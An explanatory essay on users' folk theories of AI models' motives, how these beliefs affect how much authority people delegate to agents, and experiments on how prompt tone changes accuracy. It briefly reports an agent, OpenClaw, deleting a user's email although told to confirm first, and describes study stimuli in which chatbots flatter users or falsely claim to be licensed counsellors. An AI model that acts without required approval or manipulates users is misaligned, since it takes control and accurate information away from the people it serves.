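# What users believe motivates AI models, and how much authority they grant them

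## Folk theories, trust and delegation: the ideas needed

An AI agent is a language model that can use software to do things such as send email, edit files or make payments. Users have to decide how much an agent may do on its own, and their decision depends partly on what they think motivates it. Some believe that a model works better, or more loyally, when they treat it with respect, show it trust or manage it as they would an employee. How this belief affects users and the work they delegate is a separate question from whether models respond to such treatment.

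An accountant with a small practice, for example, has just connected an agent to her email and calendar. Clients write to move appointments or ask for copies of old tax returns, and some of what they send is confidential. She can grant the agent one of four levels of authority.

| Level of authority | What the agent does when a client asks to move an appointment | When the accountant sees it |
|---|---|---|
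| Draft only | Writes a reply and suggests a time | Before anything happens; she sends the reply and changes the calendar herself |
| Act after approval | Prepares the reply and the calendar change, then carries out both once she confirms | Before anything happens |
| Act and report | Sends the reply, moves the appointment and lists both in a daily summary | Afterwards, the same day |
| Act freely | Sends the reply and moves the appointment | Only if she goes looking, or the client complains |

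The big step in delegation is from approving an agent's actions beforehand to reading reports of them afterward, because the user then has to undo mistakes instead of preventing them. Users take this step when they turn on the auto-approve setting that many agents have, which lets the agent act without asking them to confirm each step.

Engineers have long ranked automation this way, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. A newer scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), has five levels named after the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only read activity logs and press an emergency stop. At the "approver" level, the agent contacts the user only when something fails or looks risky. The paper lists how to keep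 approvers from drifting into meaningless approvals as an open problem.

The level of delegation a user asks for can differ from the level the software permits. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described an agent called OpenClaw deleting email from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes it as "gaining her trust on small tasks" during that time. Yue had asked for "act after approval", but the software did not enforce this. She had good evidence that the agent worked, but only on the test inbox.

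### Two theories of a thermostat

A folk theory is an everyday explanation of how a system works. It guides how people use the system, whether or not it is correct. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and inferred two folk theories from their answers. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting produces heat faster. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but correct and the valve theory wrong.

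People who hold the feedback theory use a thermostat differently from people who hold the valve theory. Someone with the feedback theory picks a temperature and leaves the dial alone until bedtime. Someone with the valve theory who comes home to a cold house turns the dial far up, then down again, and keeps adjusting it. One informant, a well-educated man whom Kempton calls Bill, described doing this. Hourly recordings from two New Jersey townhouses fit the same contrast. One household changed the setting around waking, meals and sleep, while the other changed it almost every waking hour. Kempton did not interview those households, so it is a hypothesis that they held different theories, and he concedes that a couple fighting over the temperature could produce the same record. From his own informants and two small surveys by others, he estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least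 part of the valve theory.

The valve theory is wrong, but it correctly predicts that a higher setting burns more fuel. The real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat. One informant's husband wrongly concluded from the feedback theory that turning the heat down at night saves nothing. Bill, who held the valve theory, worked out a partial feedback theory during his interview, but seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old ways.

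Bill's case also shows that actions are a poor guide to the theory behind them. He thought a high setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes avoided one out of a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that it was sinful, and so he used the dial just as a believer in feedback would. Anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that is not human, is not a reliable sign of the mistaken theory either, since the feedback theorists were the ones who talked as if the thermostat were a little person who feels the cold and works a switch.

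The idea that respect makes a model work harder is like a valve theory, with more courtesy producing more effort. Psychologists call such beliefs "Theory of Machine", and In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* makes the same point as Kempton, that these beliefs can shape behaviour without being technically accurate. The accountant's version might even give her good results, though not for the reason she thinks, but her typing "please" does not prove that she holds it.

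### How a language model comes to answer as it does

A language model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment), given all the words before it. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The model learns to estimate P(next word | everything so far). To produce an answer, software picks a word using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

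A model at this stage continues text, which makes it an awkward assistant. Developers therefore train it further on conversations, and then on preferences. People, or other models used in their place, compare several answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Agents are often trained further, with rewards for finishing tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) attributes much of ChatGPT's success to the conversational training, since the underlying model was no major advance on earlier ones. Finally, the model receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request, for example to be brief and courteous.

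The model receives the accountant's request as more text. A polite request to check some dates and an insulting one are different texts, so the model assigns different probabilities to what comes next, and its answers may differ too. In human writing, rudeness often comes before unhelpful replies, and a model can reproduce that association without any wish to punish anyone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly this explanation for models' sensitivity to tone, but finds no stable relationship between tone and task performance.

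"It wants to please me" is a much stronger claim, since it means the model has a goal that concerns this particular user. Preference training gives the idea some basis, because developers use it to select for answers that people like. But they did this before the accountant started using the model, and they relied on other people's judgments. When she thanks the model, she changes the text its next answer depends on but not the model's weights, and her thanks have no effect on a new conversation with no stored notes.

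Both claims can explain why a user gets a better answer after saying please, but they lead to different expectations. If the wording itself causes the effect, it should vary with the phrase, the language and the model, and courtesy could make answers better or worse. If the model had a standing wish to serve people who treat it well, respect should help however the user expresses it, and the model should take some extra care even on tasks the user isn't watching. Knowing how training works does not settle which claim is right. Shevlin considers arguments of the form "it only predicts the next word" often too quick, and thinks limited, graded talk of a model's beliefs and desires may be warranted.

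### Trust, and what people do with it

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person accepts, checks or rejects the agent's output. Delegation means handing over a task with some authority to decide or act. The three often occur together, but one can occur without the others. The accountant may trust her agent and still send every email herself because her insurer insists on it, or distrust it and approve forty drafts unread because the workday is over.

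Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan that shows trust and delegation are distinct. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand the pump over to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted delegation to the machine better than delegation to the supposed human, which also depended on how participants thought others saw them.

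Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See add that trust should be specific to each function, which is important for an agent that has many. The accountant's agent may be excellent at finding free slots but bad at noticing that two clients share a surname. If she trusts the agent equally for both jobs, her trust will be miscalibrated for at least one of them.

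The usual terms for what happens when trust doesn't match capability come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. They use "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing automation, commonly after too many false alarms. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and sailed off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With AI agents, it helps to use "overreliance" more narrowly, for accepting wrong output or actions that a reasonable check would have caught. A user who accepts a wrong date from an agent when the right one is in the client's email is overrelying on it, but a user who misses an error that would have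 taken a specialist a week to find is not.

People's beliefs about a system's motives can be among their grounds for trusting it. Lee and See sort these grounds into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). In trust between people, purpose includes loyalty and benevolence. Lee and See write that automation "lacks intentionality" and has only the purpose its designers gave it, but they expect people to attribute motives to it as it becomes more humanlike. Trust based on purpose can also form first. In a study by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what a system was for began with a high level of this kind of trust.

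Lee and See report that trust based on an understanding of someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. The finding comes from research on close relationships between people, and it may not transfer to AI. If it does, an accountant who thinks her AI agent is loyal will be less alarmed by its mistakes than someone who judges it only by how many it makes.

### Politeness to machines: habit or belief

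Decades before ChatGPT, researchers reported that people are polite to computers. In a 1994 experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford, a computer tutored students, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the tutor on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who rated it on an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. The first group seemed to be sparing the machine's feelings.

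A later experiment, reported in *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), tested whether computers could influence people's judgments as well as their manners. The researchers had 56 students rank twelve items for survival in a desert, compare notes with a computer and rank the items again. They told some students that they and the computer were the "blue team", and told some that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. The shared evaluation made students feel part of a team, rate the computer's information more highly and move their final ranking closer to the computer's. The team label alone had no measurable effect. The computer's ranking was a fixed reshuffling of each student's own, so its contribution was no better in one condition than in another.

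Nass and colleagues held that people in such studies act as if computers deserved human treatment while knowing that they do not. In a 2000 review of the work, Nass and Moon called the politeness "overlearned", meaning a habit so well practised that people follow it without thinking, and rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the effects appeared even in users who explicitly denied that computers warranted social treatment, which supports this reading. But people's reports about their own reasons are weak evidence, and users may deny a belief only because it is embarrassing.

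The effect is now in doubt. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 participants, where the original comparison had about twenty, and found average ratings of 5.7 in both conditions. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the name of Nass's theory.) Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, but the experiment could not test that. The first result may also have been partly luck, because the original sample was so small. Heyselaar also points out that today's participants may have assumed all computers are connected, and so been polite on both.

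Researchers disagree about what this means for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the failed replication but expects social responses to persist with language models, which are newer than desktop computers and give far richer social cues. *One size fits all?*, however, reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that politeness to AI declines over an interaction, and faster than it does between people. The safest reading is that social habits towards agents are plausible but not automatic. The difference between habit and belief matters for correcting overreliance, because explaining to the accountant how a model works might change her beliefs without changing her habits.

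### From a belief to an error

The worry is that users' beliefs about an agent's motives can affect how much they trust it, and therefore how much authority they grant it, how closely they check its work, and which errors get through. The accountant thinks the agent is loyal because she treats it well. She therefore expects it to be careful with her clients, moves it from "act after approval" to "act and report", and skims a summary in the evening instead of reading each message. One day the agent sends a client's tax return to the wrong person.

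Any link between belief and authority can fail. Bill's scruples kept him from acting on his theory, and other people hardly use their controls. In *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, a twelve-month study of 47 flats, about a quarter of households made little or no use of their heating controls. Similarly, if an accountant never opens her agent's settings, the agent has the authority its vendor chose, whatever she believes about its motives. People can also grant an agent more authority for reasons unrelated to its motives, above all lack of time.

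A simple formula separates the question about models from the question about people. If the agent takes N actions, a share p of them are wrong, and the person catches a share c of the wrong ones, then N × p × (1 − c) errors get through. Suppose the agent handles 200 emails a week and gets one in a hundred wrong. If the accountant reads each email before it goes out and catches nine errors in ten, she misses one bad email every five weeks. If she only skims the summary and catches two in ten, she misses eight every five weeks, and she notices the others only after they have reached a client.

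If courtesy improves a model's work, it does so by changing p. The accountant's belief that it does affects N and c, because it changes how much she hands over and how closely she checks. Even if courtesy halved the agent's errors, the polite accountant who skims would still miss four bad emails in those five weeks, while a brusque colleague who reads everything first would miss one.

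## Finding out what users think moves a model

A user's beliefs about what motivates a model are hard to discover. Typing "please" does not reveal them, and a user who is asked outright may make up a theory on the spot or deny a belief that is embarrassing. Researchers have tried group discussions, interviews, metaphors and multiple-choice questions. Few of them set out to ask users what motivates a model, so most of the evidence about motives comes from studies with other aims.

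### Four ways of asking

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to collect laypeople's folk theories of chatbots like ChatGPT. The theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what the chatbot is like, and what users expect of it. Participants had formed them by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories shaped how they used chatbots. Focus groups are good at bringing out this kind of reasoning because participants have to explain themselves to each other, but the others may adopt a theory from one confident speaker.

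Interviews avoid that problem and leave time for follow-up questions. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students for an hour each. All but one used language models. The interviewers also asked how the students' friends used the models, since people are often more candid about others than about themselves. The students switched between treating the model as a tool and treating it as something humanlike, depending on which problem they were trying to manage. A single interview may therefore record only one of these views.

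Vocabulary is also a problem. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that interviewees in the United States and India had no clear words for what chatbots do, so they used human ones such as "thinking". When the accountant says her agent "didn't like" her last message, she may be describing a motive or may lack a better verb.

Asking people for metaphors is an indirect way to learn what they believe about AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They told participants that accuracy did not matter. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors, which they grouped into 20 categories, first with clustering software and then by hand. The most common were a tool (10%),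 a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). A mirror and a child each accounted for 4%, a friend and an animal for 2% each, and a thief for 0.5%.

The researchers also measured how humanlike each metaphor was. Their software replaces "AI" in the sentence with a pronoun, and a language model estimates how probable each pronoun is:

A = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

A metaphor that scores above zero counts as humanlike. "He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero. By this measure, humanlike metaphors became 34% more common over the period. A separate score for warmth rose by 41%, while one for competence fell by 8%.

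These scores are imperfect evidence of what people believe. The pronoun test measures how English speakers use a noun, and someone who calls AI an assistant may mean only that it runs errands. The warmth score compares a metaphor's wording with lists of warm and cold words, which produces some odd results. The software scored "Shoddy thief" as warm, along with one participant's description of AI as a computer that predicts the next word with no understanding.

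The metaphors were somewhat related to trust. Demographics and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in how much participants trusted AI, and adding the metaphor categories and the scores raised this to 21%. The data cannot show whether the metaphor led to the trust or the trust to the metaphor. Participants also gave their metaphor just before they rated their trust, so the first answer may have influenced the second. The larger gap, for anyone deciding how much authority to give AI, is that participants were asked how AI works but not what makes it work well.

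Multiple-choice questions and rating scales are cheap to run and easy to compare, but people can only choose answers the researcher has thought of. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025 in which 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. The wrong options included playing video games and controlling robots, so a correct answer shows little more than that someone has heard of chatbots. A study of manipulative chatbots found that asking people to rate their own understanding is not much better.

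### Reading intent into a reply

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question of motives than the studies above. They interviewed 34 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 29, over video. Each participant read eleven short scenarios, each with two replies to the same request. One reply was neutral, and the other contained a manipulative pattern such as flattery, unrequested product recommendations or a false claim to be a licensed counsellor. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative, which one the participant preferred, and who was responsible.

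Participants explained the manipulative replies in three ways. Some thought the model was trying to persuade them. Others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group believed the model has no inner life but still described it as caring, wanting or being disappointed. Shi and colleagues give no numbers for the three groups. They suggest that people who see intent may lower their guard, as they might with a friendly person, while people who see only prediction may resist influence in general but miss it when it is subtle. Both suggestions are plausible, but the interviews tested neither.

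Participants noticed some kinds of manipulation much more readily than others. Thirty-one of the 34 participants spotted the product recommendations, but only 17 spotted the flattery. One participant called a reply that praised a user for stopping medication "heart-warming". Self-rated knowledge of AI had no clear relationship with noticing any kind of manipulation.

The method may have led participants to see some of the intent they reported. "Manipulative" describes something done on purpose, so asking whether a reply was manipulative invites people to find a purpose. Interviewers also defined the pattern for participants who had missed it. The number of people counted as having recognised the flattery rises from 17 to 25 later in the analysis, probably because of this explanation.

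The answers about responsibility suggest a distinction between attributing motives to a model and attributing them to the company behind it. For the fake counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. For a reply with invented references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Suspecting a vendor of designing a chatbot to keep customers talking is not anthropomorphism, because it attributes the motive to people. That suspicion may be a good reason to limit what an agent can do, whatever one thinks of the agent itself.

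### Six beliefs about motivation

No study here has a ready-made list of the motives that users attribute to models, so the table sorts what appears in the interviews, metaphors, surveys and public advice into six beliefs. Each belief leads to a prediction about the accountant's agent and seems to justify a different level of authority.

| Belief | What it predicts | Authority it seems to justify |
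|---|---|---|
| The model repays courtesy | Polite users get better work, even on tasks they never check | Act and report, for anyone who treats it well |
| The model fears punishment | Threats improve the work; care drops where nobody is looking | Draft only, or act after approval |
| The model works for reward | Promised tips improve the work; effort goes where the reward is | Act and report where results are easy to measure, approval elsewhere |
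| The model rises to trust | The work improves once the user grants more authority | Act freely, and early |
| The model mirrors the user | Careful requests get careful answers; the user's own mistakes come back too | Act after approval, preferably with a second person checking |
| The model has no motives | Tone matters only as wording; errors depend on the task | Whatever its record on the task and the cost of a mistake allow |

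The first belief is easy to find. In a March 2026 Talker Research poll of 2,000 American office workers, one respondent said AI is "more likely to respond in the correct way" to someone who says please. The respondent may have meant that the model is grateful, or only that polite wording improves the answer. Only a belief in the model's gratitude would give the accountant a reason to check its work less.

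Some people think longer-term and believe the model or its successors will remember how they were treated. In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 39% of respondents thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day be taken into account somehow. This belief has no bearing on how well an agent will handle a calendar tomorrow, and if anything it should make a person wary of giving the agent control.

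Users who think fear or reward motivates a model see it as something to be managed from outside. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants compared AI to a dog that learns tricks because its owner rewards it. The comparison fits training fairly well, since developers do reward some answers over others, but it fits poorly when the accountant uses the model, because training is over by then and a promised bonus is only more text in the request. The reward theory is still useful because it gives users a reason to ask what the developers actually rewarded, and whether that was the same as getting client emails right.

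The belief that a model performs better when trusted is the least documented of the six. It appears in none of the 20 metaphor categories and none of the three explanations from Shi and colleagues' interviews. It comes from management, where giving people responsibility can improve their work. It is also the riskiest belief, because the user has to grant authority before seeing any evidence and can always blame a bad result on not having trusted the model enough. Researchers can directly test prompts based on trust and prompts based on fear.

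Among the mirror metaphors were a "distorted mirror" and an echo chamber. The belief that a model mirrors its user is close to how a language model works, since each answer depends on the text before it. The belief is also useful, because an agent's agreement with the accountant is weak evidence that she is right. People can take it too far, however. One of the office workers wanted AI to learn manners from their example, but a model's weights do not change during a conversation.

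Believing that a model has no motives leads users to look at the agent's record, but it can also lead them to rely on the agent too much. One of Shi and colleagues' participants took a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact", with "no room for deception or manipulation". On this view, a machine that wants nothing has no reason to mislead anyone, but an agent can send a tax return to the wrong client without wanting anything.

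Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, criticises the slogan "just autocomplete" on related grounds. The slogan is true of how developers first train a model, but it leaves out what happens when they connect the model to tools and feed the results back to it. It sounds harmless, so a user who thinks in those terms may forget that the model can send email. Lin also points out that the same person, even a researcher, can hold both technical and informal accounts, so the table sorts beliefs rather than people. For example, the accountant might give the no-motives answer in a survey, thank the agent in the afternoon and threaten it at the end of a bad week.

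### Where the beliefs come from

The most obvious source of users' beliefs about what motivates a model is the way it writes. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) analysed more than 200,000 conversations that people had with chatbots on a free website in 2023. Users said "please" much more often in their second message than in their first, then less often after that. This is odd, because people usually say "please" in their first request to someone. The researchers conjecture that users begin by treating the chatbot as a machine, then read its fluent reply and start using the manners they use with people.

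The logs cannot confirm this, because people who write a second message may differ from those who stop after one. The pattern also fits poorly with evidence, cited in *Talking Past the Machine*, that politeness to AI declines during an interaction. A small experiment does support the general idea that humanlike cues matter. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues had 25 people use ChatGPT by voice and by text, and found that speaking made it seem more conscious and the users more polite.

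Whether users see a motive in a model's mistakes can also depend on their experience. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. Users with a background in computer science, or with a lot of practice, treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, and found it uncanny. An office that gives an agent to a new user should expect the agent's first strange email to alarm them, largely because they are inexperienced.

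Prompting tips spread the courtesy theory more directly. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* lists better replies among the possible benefits of good manners. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* quotes an executive at a marketing software company who puts the improvement at "up to 30%". That figure describes the best case and is compatible with no effect, or a negative one, in most others. The executive explains that polite prompts trigger patterns associated with helpful human writing, so the claim is again about wording. By the time such a tip reaches an office, it has likely become a claim that the model tries harder when people are nice to it.

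Well-known people in the industry have added to the confusion. In May 2025 Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said on the All-In podcast that AI models in general tend to do better if people threaten them, even with physical violence. His position made this sound like inside knowledge. A month earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that users' pleases and thank-yous cost his company tens of millions of dollars, and called the money well spent. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), a study of the language of prompts, connects this to what users seem to prefer, whether from habit or from "futuristic caution". Altman's remark has no bearing on whether courtesy improves an answer, and Brin's, if true, would be evidence against the idea that kindness does. Someone who heard both could still get the impression that models have feelings that are worth trying to influence.

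Developers' advice is more careful, but users can misread it in a similar way. In its prompting guide, Anthropic has told users to think of its model Claude as a brilliant new employee who does not yet know how their organisation works. It has also suggested showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because instructions that confuse the colleague will probably confuse Claude.

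This advice is about information. A new employee, however able, does not know which clients are touchy or where the old tax returns are, and a model also lacks this information until someone puts it in writing. The guide does not say that Claude will be loyal, worry about its reputation or try to earn a promotion. Readers infer those traits from the word "employee". Taken literally, the comparison supports caution, since few accountants would let a new employee write to clients unsupervised on their first morning. It also becomes less accurate over time, because an employee will know the office after a month, whereas an agent with no stored notes starts each day without what it learned before.

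### Why people say "please"

The first belief in the table would be very widespread if most polite users thought courtesy improved the work. Surveys do find a lot of politeness, though the amount depends on the question. In Talker Research's poll of office workers, 86% said "please" and "thank you" to AI, but only 27% did so every time. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports on a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, which found that 43% were regularly polite, 18% always and 17% never.

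Fewer surveys ask for reasons. The clearest figures come from a December 2024 survey of 1,028 people in the United States and Britain by Future, the company that owns TechRadar. Among polite American users, 82% said they were polite because it is nice to be, whoever or whatever they are talking to. The other 18% said they were polite as a precaution against a robot uprising. The British figures were 83% and 17%. These two reasons account for every polite user in each country, so the results don't identify anyone who is polite to get better answers.

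"It's nice" also covers two different reasons for being polite, habit and ethics. Out of habit, a user quoted by Scientific American shows ChatGPT the manners they would show "a real person" in the same role. The ethical reason often concerns the user's own character. One of the office workers in the Talker Research poll did not want to practise being rude, even to a robot, in case the rudeness carried over to people. Neither reason involves a theory about the model. The accountant could be polite for both reasons and still think that her agent has no motives and check every email it writes.

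The office workers' poll quotes people who expect better results from politeness, but it gives no percentages for the reasons. It should also be read with caution, because a company called TripleTen commissioned it, and the company's AI growth expert says in the same press release that politeness works. The surveys show that habit, ethics and nervous jokes are common, and that some people believe politeness gets better results, but not how many say please for that reason. In the poll, 78% of top executives thought courtesy to AI was important, against 46% of staff. If some of that reflects a belief in better results, the belief is concentrated among the people who decide what agents may do.

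Users may also be less polite than they say they are. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 249,834 conversations from the Claude website in April and May 2026. The model rated 81.5% of them as blunt and 5.6% as polite. These ratings are hard to reconcile with most users being courteous most of the time, but they don't prove that the survey respondents were lying. The surveys counted people, while the model rated conversations, and heavy users may be terser than occasional ones. A single "please" in a long exchange also may not have been enough for a polite rating. In another survey, described in TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at a chatbot.

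### Identifying one's own theory

People are better at predicting what they would do in a particular case than at stating a general theory, so it helps to answer these questions with one agent and one task in mind.

1. The agent sends a client the wrong date. Is your first thought that it misread something, that it was careless, or that you had been short with it that morning?
2. Would you expect worse work tomorrow if you dropped every "please" and changed nothing else? If so, is that because of the wording, or because the agent would mind?
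3. Do you expect it to take extra care on work you will never look at? What is that expectation based on?
4. After a bad mistake, would you encourage it, threaten it, rewrite the instructions or reduce its permissions?
5. Lin's diagnostic question has two halves: which concrete tasks can this system reliably perform, and what kind of agency are you quietly attributing to it?
6. Suppose you learned for certain that the agent wants nothing and has no attitude to you at all. Which of its permissions would you take back?

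## Testing whether politeness changes the answers

People who believe a model repays courtesy expect a request to get a better answer when it is polite. Researchers can test this with questions that have known answers. They put different opening phrases in front of each question, such as a courteous one or an insult, and leave the rest unchanged. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so they usually run every version several times. They compare the versions question by question, so that a hard question counts equally against the polite prompt and the rude one.

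Such an experiment measures the effect of wording, so it offers only indirect evidence about motives.

### Two questions out of fifty

Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Pennsylvania State University have run a series of these experiments. In the first, reported in *Mind Your Tone* (2025), they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history. ChatGPT had written both the questions and the answer key.

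Each question came in five tones. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a very rude one "Hey gofer, figure this out." The neutral version had no opening. GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, and it went through all 50 questions ten times in each tone.

Average accuracy rose with each step from polite to rude, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones. Dobariya and Kumar compared the tones in pairs with a t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. For eight of the ten pairs, the estimate was less than one time in twenty, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

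On 50 questions, however, four percentage points is two questions. GPT-4o got an average of 40.4 right with very polite prompts and 42.4 with very rude ones. Whether this matters depends on how much the score would have changed with a different set of 50 questions. The standard error gives the typical size of that chance variation. For a share *a* of correct answers on *n* questions, it is:

SE = √( a × (1 − a) / n ) = √( 0.808 × 0.192 / 50 ) ≈ 0.056

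The score of 80.8% therefore has a sampling error of about 5.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the scores for the politest and rudest prompts.

The comparison between tones can be more precise than either score, because both tones faced the same questions. The paired formula, given in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), uses the difference *d* between the two tones on each question:

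SE = √( Var(d) / n )

Suppose that two questions went from wrong to right when the prompt turned rude, and the other 48 stayed the same. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.8 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly −2 to +10 points. This includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance. If tone made no difference, each changed question would be equally likely to favour either tone, and both would favour the same tone half the time.

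The t-tests looked much more convincing because they compared runs instead of questions. With very polite prompts, GPT-4o got 40 or 41 questions right in every run, since it was answering the same questions in nearly the same way. Repeating the runs is like interviewing the same 50 voters ten times, which produces 500 interviews but the views of only 50 people. Ten runs can show that rude prompts did better on these 50 questions, but showing that they do better in general would require new questions.

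*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of AI model tests, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, groups all the repeats of a question when it estimates the error, because counting them as separate observations makes the error look too small.

### The gap nearly disappears

Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put the same 50 questions to GPT-4o again in February 2026 and got a different result, which they report in a second paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone*.

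| Tone | Accuracy, October 2025 paper | Accuracy, February 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

By February, the gap between very polite and very rude prompts to GPT-4o had shrunk from two questions to a fifth of a question, so insulting the model would have gained users almost nothing. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in the first experiment but significantly better in the rerun, although the questions were the same and the statistical test again compared runs. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

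The second paper, from May 2026, also included a larger test of 570 questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models. At that size, the sampling error of a score near 80% falls to about 1.7 points. Dobariya and Kumar tested four models and added two tones, one flattering ("You are the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed") and one threatening ("If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you").

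Across the seven tones, accuracy varied by only 1.3 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.1 for GPT-4o, but by 11.1 for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper version of Flash.

Most of the large differences came from extreme tones. Flash Lite scored 70.9% with neutral prompts, 67.0% with very rude ones, 64.2% with threats and 60.5% with lavish flattery. Its scores for polite, very polite and mildly rude prompts were all between 72.5% and 73.0%, and none differed significantly from its neutral score.

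These results for Flash Lite are better supported than most, partly because Dobariya and Kumar had to compare the tones question by question. The model gave effectively identical answers in all ten runs, which left no variation between runs to analyse. The drops for flattery, threats and extreme rudeness all passed the question-by-question test.

For the other three models, they compared runs again. GPT-5-nano's 11-point drop under threats amounts to 63 questions, too many to attribute to the choice of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest under threats, but it got only seven or eight more of the 570 questions right than with neutral prompts.

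Another problem is that the neutral prompts had no opening, while the others began with two or three sentences of flattery or threats. A model that did worse after a threat may have been reacting to the threat or just to the extra text.

### Tone and the length of an answer

Kumar and Dobariya (July 2026) dealt with this in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* by giving every tone, including neutral, an opening of 18 to 25 words. They also told the models to show their reasoning before choosing an answer letter, and counted the tokens (words or word fragments) in each response. The table shows the lowest and highest results in the two larger tests and the tone that produced each.

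| Model | May 2026, letter only | July 2026, reasoning shown | Average tokens per answer, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% (threatening) to 81.3% (neutral) | 87.8% (neutral) to 89.0% (rude) | 223 (rude) to 291 (flattering) |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2% (threatening) to 82.4% (neutral) | 86.2% (polite) to 87.0% (very rude) | 1,199 (rude) to 1,379 (very polite) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% (neutral) to 90.7% (threatening) | 87.7% (rude) to 90.1% (neutral) | 725 (rude) to 942 (threatening) |
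| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% (flattering) to 73.0% (polite) | 85.3% (rude) to 88.3% (neutral) | 1,222 (neutral) to 2,195 (polite) |

Each model's accuracy now varied by less than three points across tones, and the ranking of the tones changed. Neutral prompts went from best to worst for GPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-nano, which had lost 11 points under threats in May, did slightly better with threats than with neutral prompts.

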